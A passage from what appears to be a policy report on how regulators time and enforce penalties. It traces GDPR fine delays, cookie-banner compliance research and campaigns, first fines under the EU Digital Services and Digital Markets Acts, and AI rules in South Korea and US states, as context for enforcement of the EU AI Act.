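The companies have paid much less than that. In late 2025, Digital Watch's *New EU rules aim to accelerate GDPR complaint handling* reported that companies owed the Irish authority more than €4 billion in unpaid fines. That was nearly the total of all the GDPR fines Ireland had imposed by then. Under Irish law, the authority cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it, and a company can delay this for years by appealing. WhatsApp, for instance, challenged both the Irish fine and the Board's decision behind it. The EU's General Court refused to hear the challenge to the Board's decision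 in December 2022, and WhatsApp appealed. Amazon did not get a first ruling on its 2021 fine until March 2025, when it lost and then appealed.

Late payment reduces the effective cost of a fine, as a late decision does. If a company discounts future costs at 10% a year and pays no interest on the fine, paying €225 million five years after the decision is equivalent to paying about €140 million on the day of the decision.

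### Deadlines for cross-border cases

The EU responded to the delays with Regulation 2025/2518, published in December 2025, which sets deadlines for cross-border cases. heise online's *GDPR* describes it as aimed mainly at the "Ireland problem". It entered into force on 1 January 2026, but it covers only cases that begin after 2 April 2027, according to Matheson's *New Era for Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*. The first cases with deadlines will therefore begin almost nine years after the GDPR started to apply.

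The law, the European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025), gives the lead authority 15 months from when it confirms that a case is its own to send a draft decision to the other authorities. It can extend this once, by up to 12 months, if the case is exceptionally complex. The limit for simple cases is 12 months. Within the first three months, the lead authority must also circulate a summary of the key issues, so that the others can object to the scope of the investigation while there is still time to change it. If they cannot agree on the scope of a case that began with a complaint, the Board decides. An early summary would have helped in the Twitter case, where the other authorities asked for wider findings after the investigation had finished.

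The deadlines would have made less difference. Ireland took about 16 months to produce its draft decision on Twitter, one month over the basic limit, and just over 24 months on WhatsApp, which is within the extended limit. The limit also covers only the draft, not the disputes at the Board, the final decision or any court case that follows.

An authority that misses a deadline can still pursue its case, because a late step remains valid. Otherwise, a company could escape a fine by dragging out the investigation. But courts will take missed deadlines into account when complainants sue an authority for failing to act, as Arthur Cox's *Cross-Border Processing Complaints* (2025) explains. If the lead authority misses even its extended deadline, another authority that has warned of an urgent need to protect people can take provisional measures in its own country.

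The Czech government supported the law but regretted that its rigid deadlines would add to the load on authorities already taking on work under other digital laws, according to a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679*. The concern is reasonable because the law provides no investigators. A deadline speeds up an authority that was putting off a decision, but one that lacks investigators will either miss it or meet it with a weaker case.

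### What one central enforcer avoids

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, wherever a developer has its European headquarters, so the AI Office avoids the lead-authority problem. The Commission follows one set of procedural rules and does not have to circulate a draft fine to 27 national authorities and wait for their objections. If the WhatsApp case is a guide, skipping that step would save about eight months at the end of a large case. Having a single enforcer also removes a developer's incentive to choose its headquarters based on the local regulator.

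The AI Act also removes some of the legal uncertainty. It explicitly requires intent or negligence, and it lets the Commission fine a company directly without first identifying a guilty manager, a question that took five years to settle under the GDPR. Fines should also be easier to collect, because a challenge before the Court of Justice does not automatically suspend a Commission fine. In competition cases, companies that appeal normally have to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee.

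Ireland spent two years investigating WhatsApp, and other authorities caused little of that delay, so the AI Office could easily take as long. It must find out what happened inside a technically complicated company, apply duties that no court has interpreted, and let a well-funded opponent see the evidence and respond to it. It needs enough specialists to do this for several developers at once. It also has no earlier AI Act fines to compare against, and the ICO was in roughly the same position in July 2019. The AI Office could avoid the ICO's embarrassment by publishing a method for calculating fines before it announces any.

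Central enforcement also removes a safeguard. Consultation delayed the WhatsApp decision but multiplied the fine, because eight authorities saw the draft and had the right to object. Under the AI Act, nobody has a comparable right to object to a fine that is too low. France could fine Google while Ireland was still investigating because the case happened to fall outside the lead-authority system. If the AI Office is slow to act against a model developer, no national authority can step in to enforce the developer's duties.

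## Did companies comply while GDPR fines were rare?

Most of the evidence on how companies reacted to the GDPR comes from websites, because anyone who visits a site can record what it does. When a page loads, it usually connects the visitor's browser to outside vendors that sell advertising, count visitors or supply videos. Many vendors store a cookie, a small file that lets them recognise the same browser later. An older law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires sites to get consent before placing cookies they don't strictly need, and the GDPR made the definition of consent stricter. Cookie banners became much more common as a result.

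Regulators imposed no major fines over website cookies until December 2020. During GDPR's first two and a half years, the maximum fine was very high, but sites were very unlikely to be fined.

### A sudden fall and a quick recovery

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) counted the vendors on 27,303 websites drawn from the 2,000 most visited in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. They loaded the home pages 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be in France. They never clicked on a consent banner, so every vendor they recorded had loaded before the visitor agreed to anything.

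Just before the GDPR took effect, the average site used 14.5 vendors. A week later it used 12.4, a fall of 15%. Sites made about three-quarters of this cut within days of the deadline, despite two years' notice. The number then rose again, and by December it was slightly higher than before the law. Use of advertising vendors, which regulators had criticised most, fell by 24% and was still 6% down at the end of the year.

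Johnson and colleagues only speculate that weak enforcement contributed to the rebound in websites' use of vendors, and they had good reason to be cautious. The GDPR affected websites all over the world, so the study had no comparison group. Vendor use had also been growing for years, and they estimate that continued growth at the earlier rate would explain about a fifth of the rebound. Sites restored only a third of the connections they had cut, and most of the recovery came from connections to vendors they hadn't used before, which looks less like a return to old habits. But a site that adds new vendors before asking for consent probably isn't very worried about its regulator.

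The size of the possible fine does seem to have mattered at first. Sites with only a small share of EU visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly EU visitors. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover. A site with few European visitors earns little from them but risks a fine based on its global revenue. The AI Act's maximum fine also depends on worldwide turnover, so it may have a similar effect on developers that sell little in Europe.

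Peukert and colleagues found similar results in *Regulatory spillovers and data governance* (2022), using data on what websites loaded for American visitors. The GDPR doesn't protect those visitors, so the data could show a change only where sites had altered their pages for everyone.

Both studies also found that the market became more concentrated. When a site used both Google's advertising platform and a rival and then dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. Google's share of all connections between sites and vendors rose from 28.8% to 31.9% in the first week. The number of vendors is therefore a poor measure of privacy, because visitors' data went to fewer companies but a larger share of it went to Google.

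*Before and after GDPR* (2021) found that tracking by outside companies in apps on the UK Google Play Store did not change much after GDPR. The same few companies remained dominant, and 15% of apps still contained more than ten trackers.

### Banners without a real choice

By September 2019, many sites had installed a banner, but few banners gave visitors a fair choice. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined 680 of the 10,000 most visited British websites, all of which used one of the five most common consent tools. They checked three conditions:

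- visitors give consent by a clear action, such as clicking a button, and not just by scrolling or staying on the page;
- rejecting all tracking takes no more clicks than accepting it;
- the site has not ticked any optional boxes in advance.

Only 11.8% of the sites met all three minimum conditions. Half had no button for rejecting everything, about a third treated actions such as scrolling or visiting the site as consent, and 56% had ticked optional boxes in advance. Sites that met the conditions may still have broken the law in other ways. The study covered only sites with those five tools, so its results may not apply to sites that built their own banners.

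Legal uncertainty doesn't explain all of the noncompliance. Regulators disagreed about some designs, but more than half the sites used pre-ticked boxes, which the GDPR's text rules out.

Money is a more likely explanation. In an experiment with 40 people, Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the reject button from a banner's first page raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that advertising prices fall by about half when advertisers can't identify a visitor by cookie. Together, these figures imply that including a reject button on the first page could cost a site very roughly a tenth of its advertising revenue. With hardly any risk of a fine, many sites put up a banner, which was cheap and visible, but avoided the part of complying that would have reduced their revenue.

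### The CNIL's cookie campaign

France's CNIL did more than most authorities to change this. It could act without waiting for Ireland's regulator because it enforced the French law implementing the ePrivacy Directive, which has no lead-authority system.

On 1 October 2020 the CNIL published final guidelines and a recommendation, which said that refusing cookies must be as easy as accepting them. It gave sites until 31 March 2021 to adapt, but in December 2020 it still fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies. By the deadline, companies therefore had recent proof that the CNIL would fine them.

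The deadline itself had a small effect. Johnson and colleagues, who had kept scanning websites, found that the average number of vendors fell by 3.6% in the four weeks around it, mostly in a single week. The response was much smaller than in May 2018, though vendor use had already been falling for over a year.

The CNIL then carried out 125 online compliance checks and ordered 94 organisations to change their practices, in three waves between May and December 2021, according to its *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023). Three-quarters of the checks led to an order despite the six months' notice, although the CNIL may have chosen sites it already suspected. The first wave of orders went to about 20 organisations, mostly large digital companies. They had one month to comply and risked fines of up to 2% of turnover, according to the CNIL's *Cookies equally easily accepted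 or refused*. The CNIL closed the orders after the sites corrected the problems.

The CNIL treated the largest platforms differently, starting penalty proceedings without first ordering them to comply. It reasoned that they couldn't have missed the new rules and had the means to comply immediately. On 31 December 2021 it fined Google another €150 million and Facebook €60 million because their banners made refusing cookies harder than accepting them, and gave them three months to fix the problem. Google then redesigned its banner across the EU.

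To measure the results of its campaign, the CNIL tracked the 1,000 most popular websites in France from January 2021 to August 2022. It counted the third-party cookies that each site placed before the visitor had made any choice. The share of sites placing more than six of these fell from 24% to 12%, and the share placing none rose from 20% to 29%.

The CNIL credits its campaign with this improvement, but browser changes may also have contributed. Apple's Safari had blocked such cookies by default since March 2020, and Google had announced plans to do the same in Chrome, so advertisers already had reason to look for other ways to track people. The CNIL's count doesn't distinguish between the two causes. Reject buttons are better evidence of the campaign's effect, because browser changes give sites no reason to add them.

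### Did the fines on Google and Facebook change other sites?

*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) uses archived web pages to reconstruct the banners on 11,364 sites in 30 European countries. One of the researchers works at the CNIL. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout the study, the share offering both an accept and a reject button rose from 3% in September 2018 to 31% in September 2024.

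In France, the big increase in reject buttons came soon after the fines on Google and Facebook. By March 2022, 16% more sites had a reject button, and another 22% added one by September. Dimova and colleagues saw no similar jump after the CNIL published its recommendation or after the period for adapting ended. The small fall in vendors at the deadline is consistent with this, because a site can drop a few vendors without giving visitors an easy way to refuse the rest.

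The timing strongly suggests that fines on two companies changed the behaviour of others, as they did among the American paper mills that Shimshack and Ward studied. But the French result comes from only 81 sites, and the software missed almost half of the banners that people could find by hand. Sites may also have had other reasons to change in those months. The privacy group noyb was threatening hundreds of websites with complaints, and in April 2022 Google announced its new banner, which gave other sites a model to copy.

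*Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) also links the spread of reject buttons to the French fines. It concludes that most sites comply quickly once a ruling makes clear that a specific design is illegal. However, some sites seem to have switched to designs whose legality was still disputed. The study found paywalls, which make visitors accept tracking or pay, on 6.3% of EU websites, compared with 0.7% in the first study to count them.

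Dimova and colleagues found that sites complied more often in countries whose authorities had brought more cookie cases (a correlation of 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match). Compliance was more strongly correlated with published guidance, at 0.62. These are correlations across only 23 countries, and the table shows how widely individual countries depart from the pattern.

| Country | Cookie cases | Recorded fines | Sites with a reject button, 2024 |
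|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 15 | None | 61% |
| Spain | 74 | €37 million | 43% |
| Slovakia | None | None | 43% |
| France | 43 | €645 million | 42% |
| Poland | 2 | €40,000 | 20% |
| Lithuania | None | None | 14% |

Denmark had the best compliance record without any recorded fines, and Slovakia did as well as France without bringing any cases. Slovak sites may have been reacting to enforcement elsewhere, which Dimova and colleagues call a spillover effect. National attitudes to privacy could also explain some of the differences. Authorities don't choose at random when to start enforcing, so *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024), which compares countries that began enforcing early and late, does not treat the difference between them as an effect of enforcement.

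Guidance probably made the French fines more effective. By the time the CNIL fined Google and Facebook, it had been telling sites for 15 months that refusing cookies must be as easy as accepting them. A site owner who read about the fines could therefore check their own banner for the same fault. But before the fines, the guidance had not produced a visible jump in the use of reject buttons.

### Warnings from a regulator and from a campaign group

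On 31 May 2021, noyb began sending companies draft complaints about their cookie banners. It told each company how to fix the problems and said it would file the complaint with a data protection authority if the company didn't. The first batch covered 516 websites, whose operators had 30 days to respond.

noyb (2021) reported that companies fixed 42% of the violations in that time, but only 18% of the companies fixed everything. Of the companies with each fault, 68% removed pre-ticked boxes and 42% added a reject button, but only 18% made it as easy to withdraw consent as to give it. Some companies told noyb that they feared losing out to competitors that wouldn't comply. Others wanted a clear ruling from an authority first. noyb reviewed the banners of Amazon, Twitter, Google and Facebook separately, and all four companies refused to settle.

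The warnings also affected sites that had not received one. *More Cookie Banners to go* (noyb, 2022) reports that so many other sites had improved by the time noyb prepared its next batch of warnings that it had to scan them all again. noyb calls this deterrence, but says the companies selling banner software may also have told their customers about the complaints. Dimova and colleagues' data fit noyb's account fairly well. Among sites using OneTrust, the software noyb had targeted, the share with a reject button rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022. The French fines came in the middle of that period, so the whole increase can't be attributed to noyb.

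Later warnings worked less well. In the last round, companies fixed only 24% of violations, even though they had 60 days. In noyb's *Final round of “One Trust” cookie banners*, chairman Max Schrems says that only the hopeless cases were left. That is plausible, since the more willing sites had already changed. But the lack of penalties could also explain the figures. In 2022, noyb was still waiting for the first decisions on the complaints it had filed in August 2021, so companies that received warnings could see that ignoring one in 2021 had not yet led to a penalty.

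Britain's ICO had the power to act on its warnings. In late 2023 it reviewed the 100 most visited websites in the UK and wrote to 53 of them about their cookies, as Slaughter and May's *The ICO’s cookie focus is extending to ad tech* describes. Of those 53 sites, 38 changed their banners and four more promised to do so within a month, according to GDPR Local's *ICO Targets Top 1,000 UK Websites for Cookie Compliance*.

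In January 2025, after assessing the top 200 sites and raising concerns with 134 of them, the ICO (2025) extended the campaign to the top 1,000. The final count, which the ICO (2025) published that December, is the clearest evidence of how sites behaved with and without a warning. Only 415 of the 1,000 sites passed its checks without being contacted, more than seven years after the GDPR took effect and despite the publicity around the campaign. Another 564 failed at first but passed after the ICO contacted them. It began with letters, opened investigations where these didn't work, and issued preliminary enforcement notices in 17 cases. At the end, 21 sites were still failing.

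The table compares how many of the warned sites or organisations fixed everything that the sender had asked for.

| Warning | What the recipient risked | Fixed everything |
|---|---|---|
| noyb, 2021 | A complaint to an authority | 18% |
| noyb, last round | A complaint to an authority | 20% |
| ICO, top 100 sites | Enforcement by the ICO | 72% |
| ICO, top 1,000 sites | Enforcement by the ICO | 96% |
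| CNIL, 2021 | A fine of up to 2% of turnover | All, by the CNIL's account |

Companies complied with regulators' warnings much more often than with demands from the campaign group noyb, but the comparison exaggerates the gap. Noyb asked for more than the ICO did, and the regulators had more time to follow up. Noyb's demand for an easy way to withdraw consent may account for many of the failures. Still, fewer than half of the companies met its simpler demand, to add a reject button, within the month.

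The ICO and CNIL campaigns suggest that warnings work when they identify the fault and come from someone who can punish the recipient. A deadline also helps, mainly when it is set for the individual recipient. The CNIL's general deadline produced only a small change, but when it sent individual orders with a month to comply, every recipient complied. The campaigns don't show that a regulator can do without fines, because the CNIL had already fined Google and Amazon when it sent its orders, and British sites had seen years of cookie fines elsewhere in Europe.

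It is also too early to say how long the British improvement will last. The ICO tested each site at one point in time, and says it will keep testing because sites might return to their old practices if they think nobody is looking.

### Why cookies are an easy case

Cookie rules suit this kind of campaign unusually well. A regulator can check a banner from its own office in minutes, and noyb scanned thousands of sites automatically. Site owners who ignore a warning know that the sender can check again the next day. The fix is also simple to describe, even if it costs the owner money.

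A few suppliers also control much of the market for consent tools. Dimova and colleagues put the combined share of the three largest at 62%, so changing one supplier's standard settings can change many sites at once. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) describes a supplier that added a reject button to its banner in August 2022 because of the French fines. That supplier's customers may have become compliant without thinking about the law. The ICO worked with suppliers covering nearly 80% of the top 500 British sites, and they made their standard settings compliant, so the final count wasn't due to the ICO's letters alone.

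Dimova and colleagues think that suppliers generally did little and that website owners drove most of the change. Their main reason is that many sites using the big suppliers' tools still had no reject button in 2024. But this shows only that suppliers didn't force existing customers to switch. They may still have made it easier for owners who wanted to comply.

The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of training content, which is about as easy to check as a cookie banner. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether a frontier developer has tested a model properly for dangerous capabilities. A developer warned about inadequate testing may respond with a document that looks right, and the AI Office would have to examine the testing itself to know whether anything had changed.

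Frontier developers also have more in common with the large platforms than with the average website. The platforms turned down noyb's offer to settle. Google and Facebook still had unlawful banners nine months after the CNIL's deadline, and changed them after they were fined. A CNIL official told MLex that fines from the CNIL and other European authorities had clearly changed how large platforms behave. But in 2025 the CNIL fined Google over cookies for a third time. Cookie Information gives the amount as €325 million, more than the first two fines combined.

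## How have other new digital and AI laws timed their first penalties?

The European Commission had enforced two new digital laws against large technology companies before the AI Act. It imposed its first fine under the Digital Markets Act 13 months after the duties began, and its first under the Digital Services Act after 27 months. The same intervals, counted from 2 August 2026, would put the first fine on a model developer between September 2027 and November 2028.

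Neither law required the Commission to wait. South Korea and several American states, by contrast, have written delays or second chances into their AI rules.

### From the first questions to the first fine

The European Commission designated the first very large platforms under the Digital Services Act in April 2023, and their extra duties began four months later. Its first request for information went to X, formerly Twitter, on 12 October 2023, and it opened formal proceedings against X that December. On 18 January 2024 it sent requests to 17 services. By the end of April 2024 it had also opened cases against TikTok, Meta and the Chinese marketplace AliExpress, according to its list of enforcement actions.

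The later steps took much longer. X received preliminary findings in July 2024, but the Commission did not fine it until 5 December 2025. The €120 million fine was for misleading users with a blue checkmark that anyone could buy, keeping an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and obstructing researchers who wanted X's data. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, says the Commission based the amount on the gravity, duration and impact of the breaches.

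The table covers every fine under the two laws up to early December 2026, counting only full months.

| Company and law | Duties began | Preliminary findings | Fine | Months from duties to fine | Months from findings to fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, Digital Markets Act | March 2024 | June 2024 | April 2025, €500 million | 13 | 9 |
| Meta, Digital Markets Act | March 2024 | July 2024 | April 2025, €200 million | 13 | 9 |
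| X, Digital Services Act | August 2023 | July 2024 | December 2025, €120 million | 27 | 16 |
| Temu, Digital Services Act | September 2024 | July 2025 | May 2026, €200 million | 19 | 10 |
| AliExpress, Digital Services Act | August 2023 | June 2025 | July 2026, €550 million | 34 | 13 |
| Google, Digital Markets Act | March 2024 | March 2025 | July 2026, €890 million | 28 | 16 |

The Digital Markets Act was probably faster at first because its duties are more specific. Whether Apple lets app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere is a narrower question than whether a platform has properly assessed its risks to society.

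Christoph argues that the early proceedings under the Digital Services Act mattered even without fines, because platforms that had treated compliance as a formality changed their approach once they saw the European Commission investigating. Meta's record casts doubt on this. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the Commission said Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements but that the risk stayed largely unchanged over its first four annual risk reports. The finding is preliminary and covers only one company, and others may have improved sooner. But Meta had been under investigation since April 2024, and that alone evidently did not make it fix the problem to the Commission's satisfaction.

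### Cases that ended in promises

The Digital Services Act also lets a company settle by making binding commitments, if the Commission accepts them before its final decision (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). By early December 2026, the Commission had accepted four sets of commitments, two from TikTok and one each from AliExpress and Meta.

The quickest case concerned TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos. On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings and announced that it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. It promised to withdraw them from the EU permanently, and the Commission made that promise binding on 5 August, 105 days after opening the case. TikTok had only just launched the scheme, in two countries, so it lost little by giving it up. The interim measures would also have taken effect long before any fine.

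The Commission fined X €120 million on the same day that TikTok settled again. Both companies had faced complaints about their advertising archives. TikTok avoided a fine by promising to fix its archive, while X contested its case. The French Foreign Ministry's *European commission fine against X* (2025) noted the contrast and said the law was meant to change behaviour, not to collect fines. This is one of the closest real cases to the tit-for-tat strategy in Scholz's model, although X's case also involved two other breaches.

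In June 2025 the Commission accepted AliExpress's commitments on matters such as the transparency of its advertising and recommendations. But the same day, it issued preliminary findings that AliExpress had not properly assessed and reduced the risk of illegal products, and 13 months later it fined the company €550 million for this. According to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026), AliExpress said it would appeal and argued that the fine ignored its improvements and voluntary commitments.

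If AliExpress is right, companies have less reason to settle part of a case while the rest continues. But its commitments had already spared it a possible fine on the points it settled, and a discount on the remaining breach would have rewarded it twice for the same promises. Improvements to its checks on illegal products are different because they relate directly to the breach that the Commission punished. A published calculation, like those the British data protection authority gave for its airline and hotel fines, would show other companies how much such improvements can reduce a fine.

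Securing commitments from a company can also take as long as fining it. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta made it too hard to report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's promise to simplify reporting became binding on 30 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, and the company has four months to carry it out. *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* (Kitson, 2026) reports that users will need two clicks instead of 11 to 20. This modest change to a menu will arrive about three and a half years after the duty began.

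### The fine for a poor risk assessment

The Temu decision is the closest precedent for the duties of frontier developers, because the Commission fined the Chinese marketplace for failing to assess systemic risks adequately. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's 2024 assessment relied on general information about online retail when it should have examined Temu's own service. The assessment also underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products and did not properly account for how the site's recommendations might spread them.

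The Commission could compare Temu's document with evidence from an independent organisation, which bought products from Temu as a mystery shopper and tested them. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained chemicals above legal limits or had parts that could choke a child.

The AI Office could do something similar by evaluating a model and comparing the results with the developer's risk report. Proving a breach would be harder, because no model test is yet as clear-cut as a safety test on a charger. OpenAI may face this kind of scrutiny first under the Digital Services Act. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, so its risk-assessment duties under that law should begin around the end of the year.

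A fine does not by itself end a breach. Temu had three months to propose a plan for correcting its assessment, and the Commission accepted one in October 2026. The Commission did not accept X's plan until July 2026. The European Board for Digital Services, which represents national regulators, had judged that plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. But the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points and gave X six months to carry it out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X's changes are therefore due in January 2027, 37 months after the Commission opened the case.

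### What Apple and Meta paid, and what they changed

The Commission opened its cases against Apple and Meta in March 2024, the same month their duties under the Digital Markets Act began. It found that Apple had stopped developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside its App Store. Meta had made users of Facebook and Instagram choose between paying for a subscription and letting it combine their personal data for advertising, with no free version that used less data.

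The Digital Markets Act allowed fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Apple's sales in its 2024 financial year were about $391 billion, and Meta's in 2024 were about $165 billion. At the exchange rate Fortune (2025) used, Apple's €500 million fine was about 1.5% of the maximum and Meta's €200 million fine about 1.4%. Each fine equalled roughly half a day of the company's sales. The campaign group EDRi welcomed the decisions but doubted that such low fines would change either company's behaviour (*Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act*, 2025).

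Besides fining Apple, the Commission ordered it to remove its restrictions within 60 days or risk further penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, as Macfarlanes explains. At the maximum rate, these penalties would have exceeded the original fine in 11 days. The AI Office cannot impose daily penalties on model developers, so a small first fine under the AI Act would put less pressure on them to comply.

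In January 2024, before its duties began, Apple allowed rival app stores in the EU but charged developers €0.50 for each first annual installation above one million. After the fine, it relaxed its rules on links to outside offers and introduced more complicated fees. Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) describes each concession as coming with new terms that helped Apple keep its position.

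In August 2026 Apple (2026) announced that it would replace the installation charge with a 5% commission on digital sales in apps distributed outside its store, and drop two other fees. It said this resolved its disagreements with the Commission over business terms and alternative distribution. The changes took effect on 1 October, 17 months after the fine. The head of one rival app store praised them, but Alex Moore of Open Web Advocacy, which campaigns for competition on the web, said the 5% commission would still give Apple a major advantage. The Commission has promised to monitor the results.

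Meta made its first important change before the fine. In November 2024, four months after the preliminary findings, it introduced a new advertising model that it said used less personal data. Munch (2025), in *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*, says the breach for which Meta was fined ended then. The Commission kept examining the new model after the fine, and in December 2025 it announced that Meta would offer users a clearer choice from January 2026. The preliminary findings seem to have been enough to prompt Meta's first change, but Meta may have acted because it expected a fine to follow.

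### Did American trade threats slow the Commission down?

Most of the companies these laws affect are American, and so are most frontier developers. In February 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries that fined American technology companies. Politicians and campaigners have since suspected that the Commission times or reduces its penalties to avoid a trade dispute.

There is some evidence that the European Commission delayed penalties. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, had said that the decisions on Apple and Meta would come in March 2025, but they came on 23 April. The best-documented postponement happened that September, in an older competition case about Google's advertising business. Reuters reported that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had objected to the timing of the fine. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine within days.

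Trade pressure may have added several months to American cases from 2025 onwards, but six cases are too few to separate this from other explanations. As the last column of the table shows, the Commission took 16 months to go from preliminary findings to a fine for both X and Google, compared with 10 and 13 months for the two Chinese marketplaces. Apple's and Meta's cases took only nine months each, most of it before Trump took office. But X's case was the first of its kind, so its lawyers and the Commission's had no earlier decision to work from, and Google's covered both its search engine and its app store.

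The evidence on the size of fines is weaker. In March 2025 newspapers quoted unnamed officials who expected small fines on Apple and Meta because Brussels wanted to avoid a confrontation. X is the only American company fined under the Digital Services Act, and its fine was the smallest. But its breaches concerned transparency rather than unsafe toys and chargers, and X is much smaller than the groups that own Temu and AliExpress.

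The Commission denies any connection between its enforcement and trade talks. When it fined Google €890 million in July 2026, it insisted that EU digital law was not up for negotiation (Gaveas, 2026, *Κομισιόν*). In an answer to the European Parliament, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the Digital Services Act, had described the Act's enforcement as "swift and decisive" and said that the findings of open investigations were confidential (European Commission, 2025, *Parliamentary question*). Such confidentiality is normal, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether a case is waiting for evidence or for trade talks.

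The Google decision supports the denial better than any statement does. The Commission announced it while new American tariffs were looming, as Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) notes. The total was the largest against one company under the Digital Markets Act, though less than 3% of the legal maximum, based on Christoph's figure for the turnover of Google's parent company. The Commission had also fined X despite American warnings, and later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. Trade pressure has probably moved some announcements by days or weeks and may have moved others by months. No public evidence shows that it has made the Commission drop a case.

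### South Korea's promised year without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP must also assess and reduce safety risks. This compute threshold is ten times the EU's for systemic risk. The Ministry of Science and ICT said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. It would advise companies and investigate only in exceptional cases, such as a death or a serious violation of rights.

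The ministry chose this delay, which is not in the law, and can extend it. Companies therefore know that they will not be fined before January 2027, but not when fines might begin. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and for breaches of the safety duties, the ministry must first order the company to correct the problem. A frontier developer has almost nothing to lose by waiting for that order, so the grace period makes little difference to deterrence. It matters more to small Korean companies, which had asked for time to understand the rules.

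### American laws with and without a second chance

California's SB 53, a law on the safety of frontier models, doesn't guarantee companies time to correct a violation before the state seeks a penalty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties from the start of 2027, so neither state can have penalised anyone under them yet. Illinois also requires independent audits, but only from 2028. Both states delayed the duties as well as the penalties, which is simpler for companies than a grace year like the AI Act's.

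Texas's AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, bans certain deliberate misuses of AI, such as building a system to encourage suicide. Before suing, the attorney general must send the company a written notice and wait 60 days. The company pays no penalty if, in that time, it corrects the breach, documents the correction and changes its policies to prevent a repeat. Otherwise, it can owe $10,000 to $12,000 per violation, or up to $200,000 for a breach that can't be corrected.

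This right to cure requires the state to warn a company before suing it, and it reduces the expected penalty for a curable first breach to zero. The state also gets little public credit for its work, because a cured breach doesn't lead to a lawsuit that competitors could learn from.

California's privacy law provides the best-known figures on how companies use a right to correct violations. Companies had to comply from January 2020, and the attorney general could enforce the law from July of that year. He had to give each company 30 days to correct a violation. In July 2021, his office reported that 75% of the companies it had notified had corrected their violations within 30 days. The other 25% were either still within their 30 days or under investigation, so the final rate may have been higher.

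That is close to the 72% of sites that fixed everything the British regulator asked for in its first cookie campaign. As in Britain, many of the faults were easy to see and fix, such as a missing link for opting out of the sale of personal data. The figure also covers only companies that received a notice, so it doesn't count others that left a breach in place because they knew a notice would come first.

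California announced its first penalty under the law in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million after failing to correct its violations within 30 days. That was 31 months after the duties began and 25 months after enforcement began, similar to the wait in X's case. Californians had already voted to end companies' automatic right to time to correct violations, starting in January 2023. Regulators can now decide whether to allow that time.

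### Who decided to wait

Legislators wrote enforcement delays into some laws, such as the first six months of California's privacy law and the AI Act's grace year. Companies can't infer anything about the regulator from these delays, but they can plan around the fixed end dates.

A regulator that announces it will delay penalties shows that it prefers to begin gently, but it can limit how much it reveals. South Korea's ministry kept the option of investigating deaths and, unlike France's data protection authority, set no end date. It said the delay would last "at least a year", so it can continue indefinitely without breaking its word. Companies will notice if January 2027 passes without a new announcement.

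The Commission has not explained why it took 16 months to reach a decision after its preliminary findings against X. Other platforms could attribute the delay to the difficulty of a first case, a shortage of staff or pressure from Washington, and they would prepare differently for each. A company that thinks the difficulty of a first case caused the delay should expect the next decision sooner and start correcting its breaches, while one that suspects pressure from Washington may spend money on lobbying there.

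## What has the AI Office done so far?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after the Commission's enforcement powers began. It sent more in the autumn, including to OpenAI and Anthropic. By early December the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings, model evaluations or fines under the rules for general-purpose models.

Before August 2026 the AI Office could only ask developers to cooperate. In June, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of the AI Act, said that once its enforcement powers began, "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory" (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The grace year is therefore evidence of how developers behaved when the regulator could not compel them.

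### Who signed the Code of Practice

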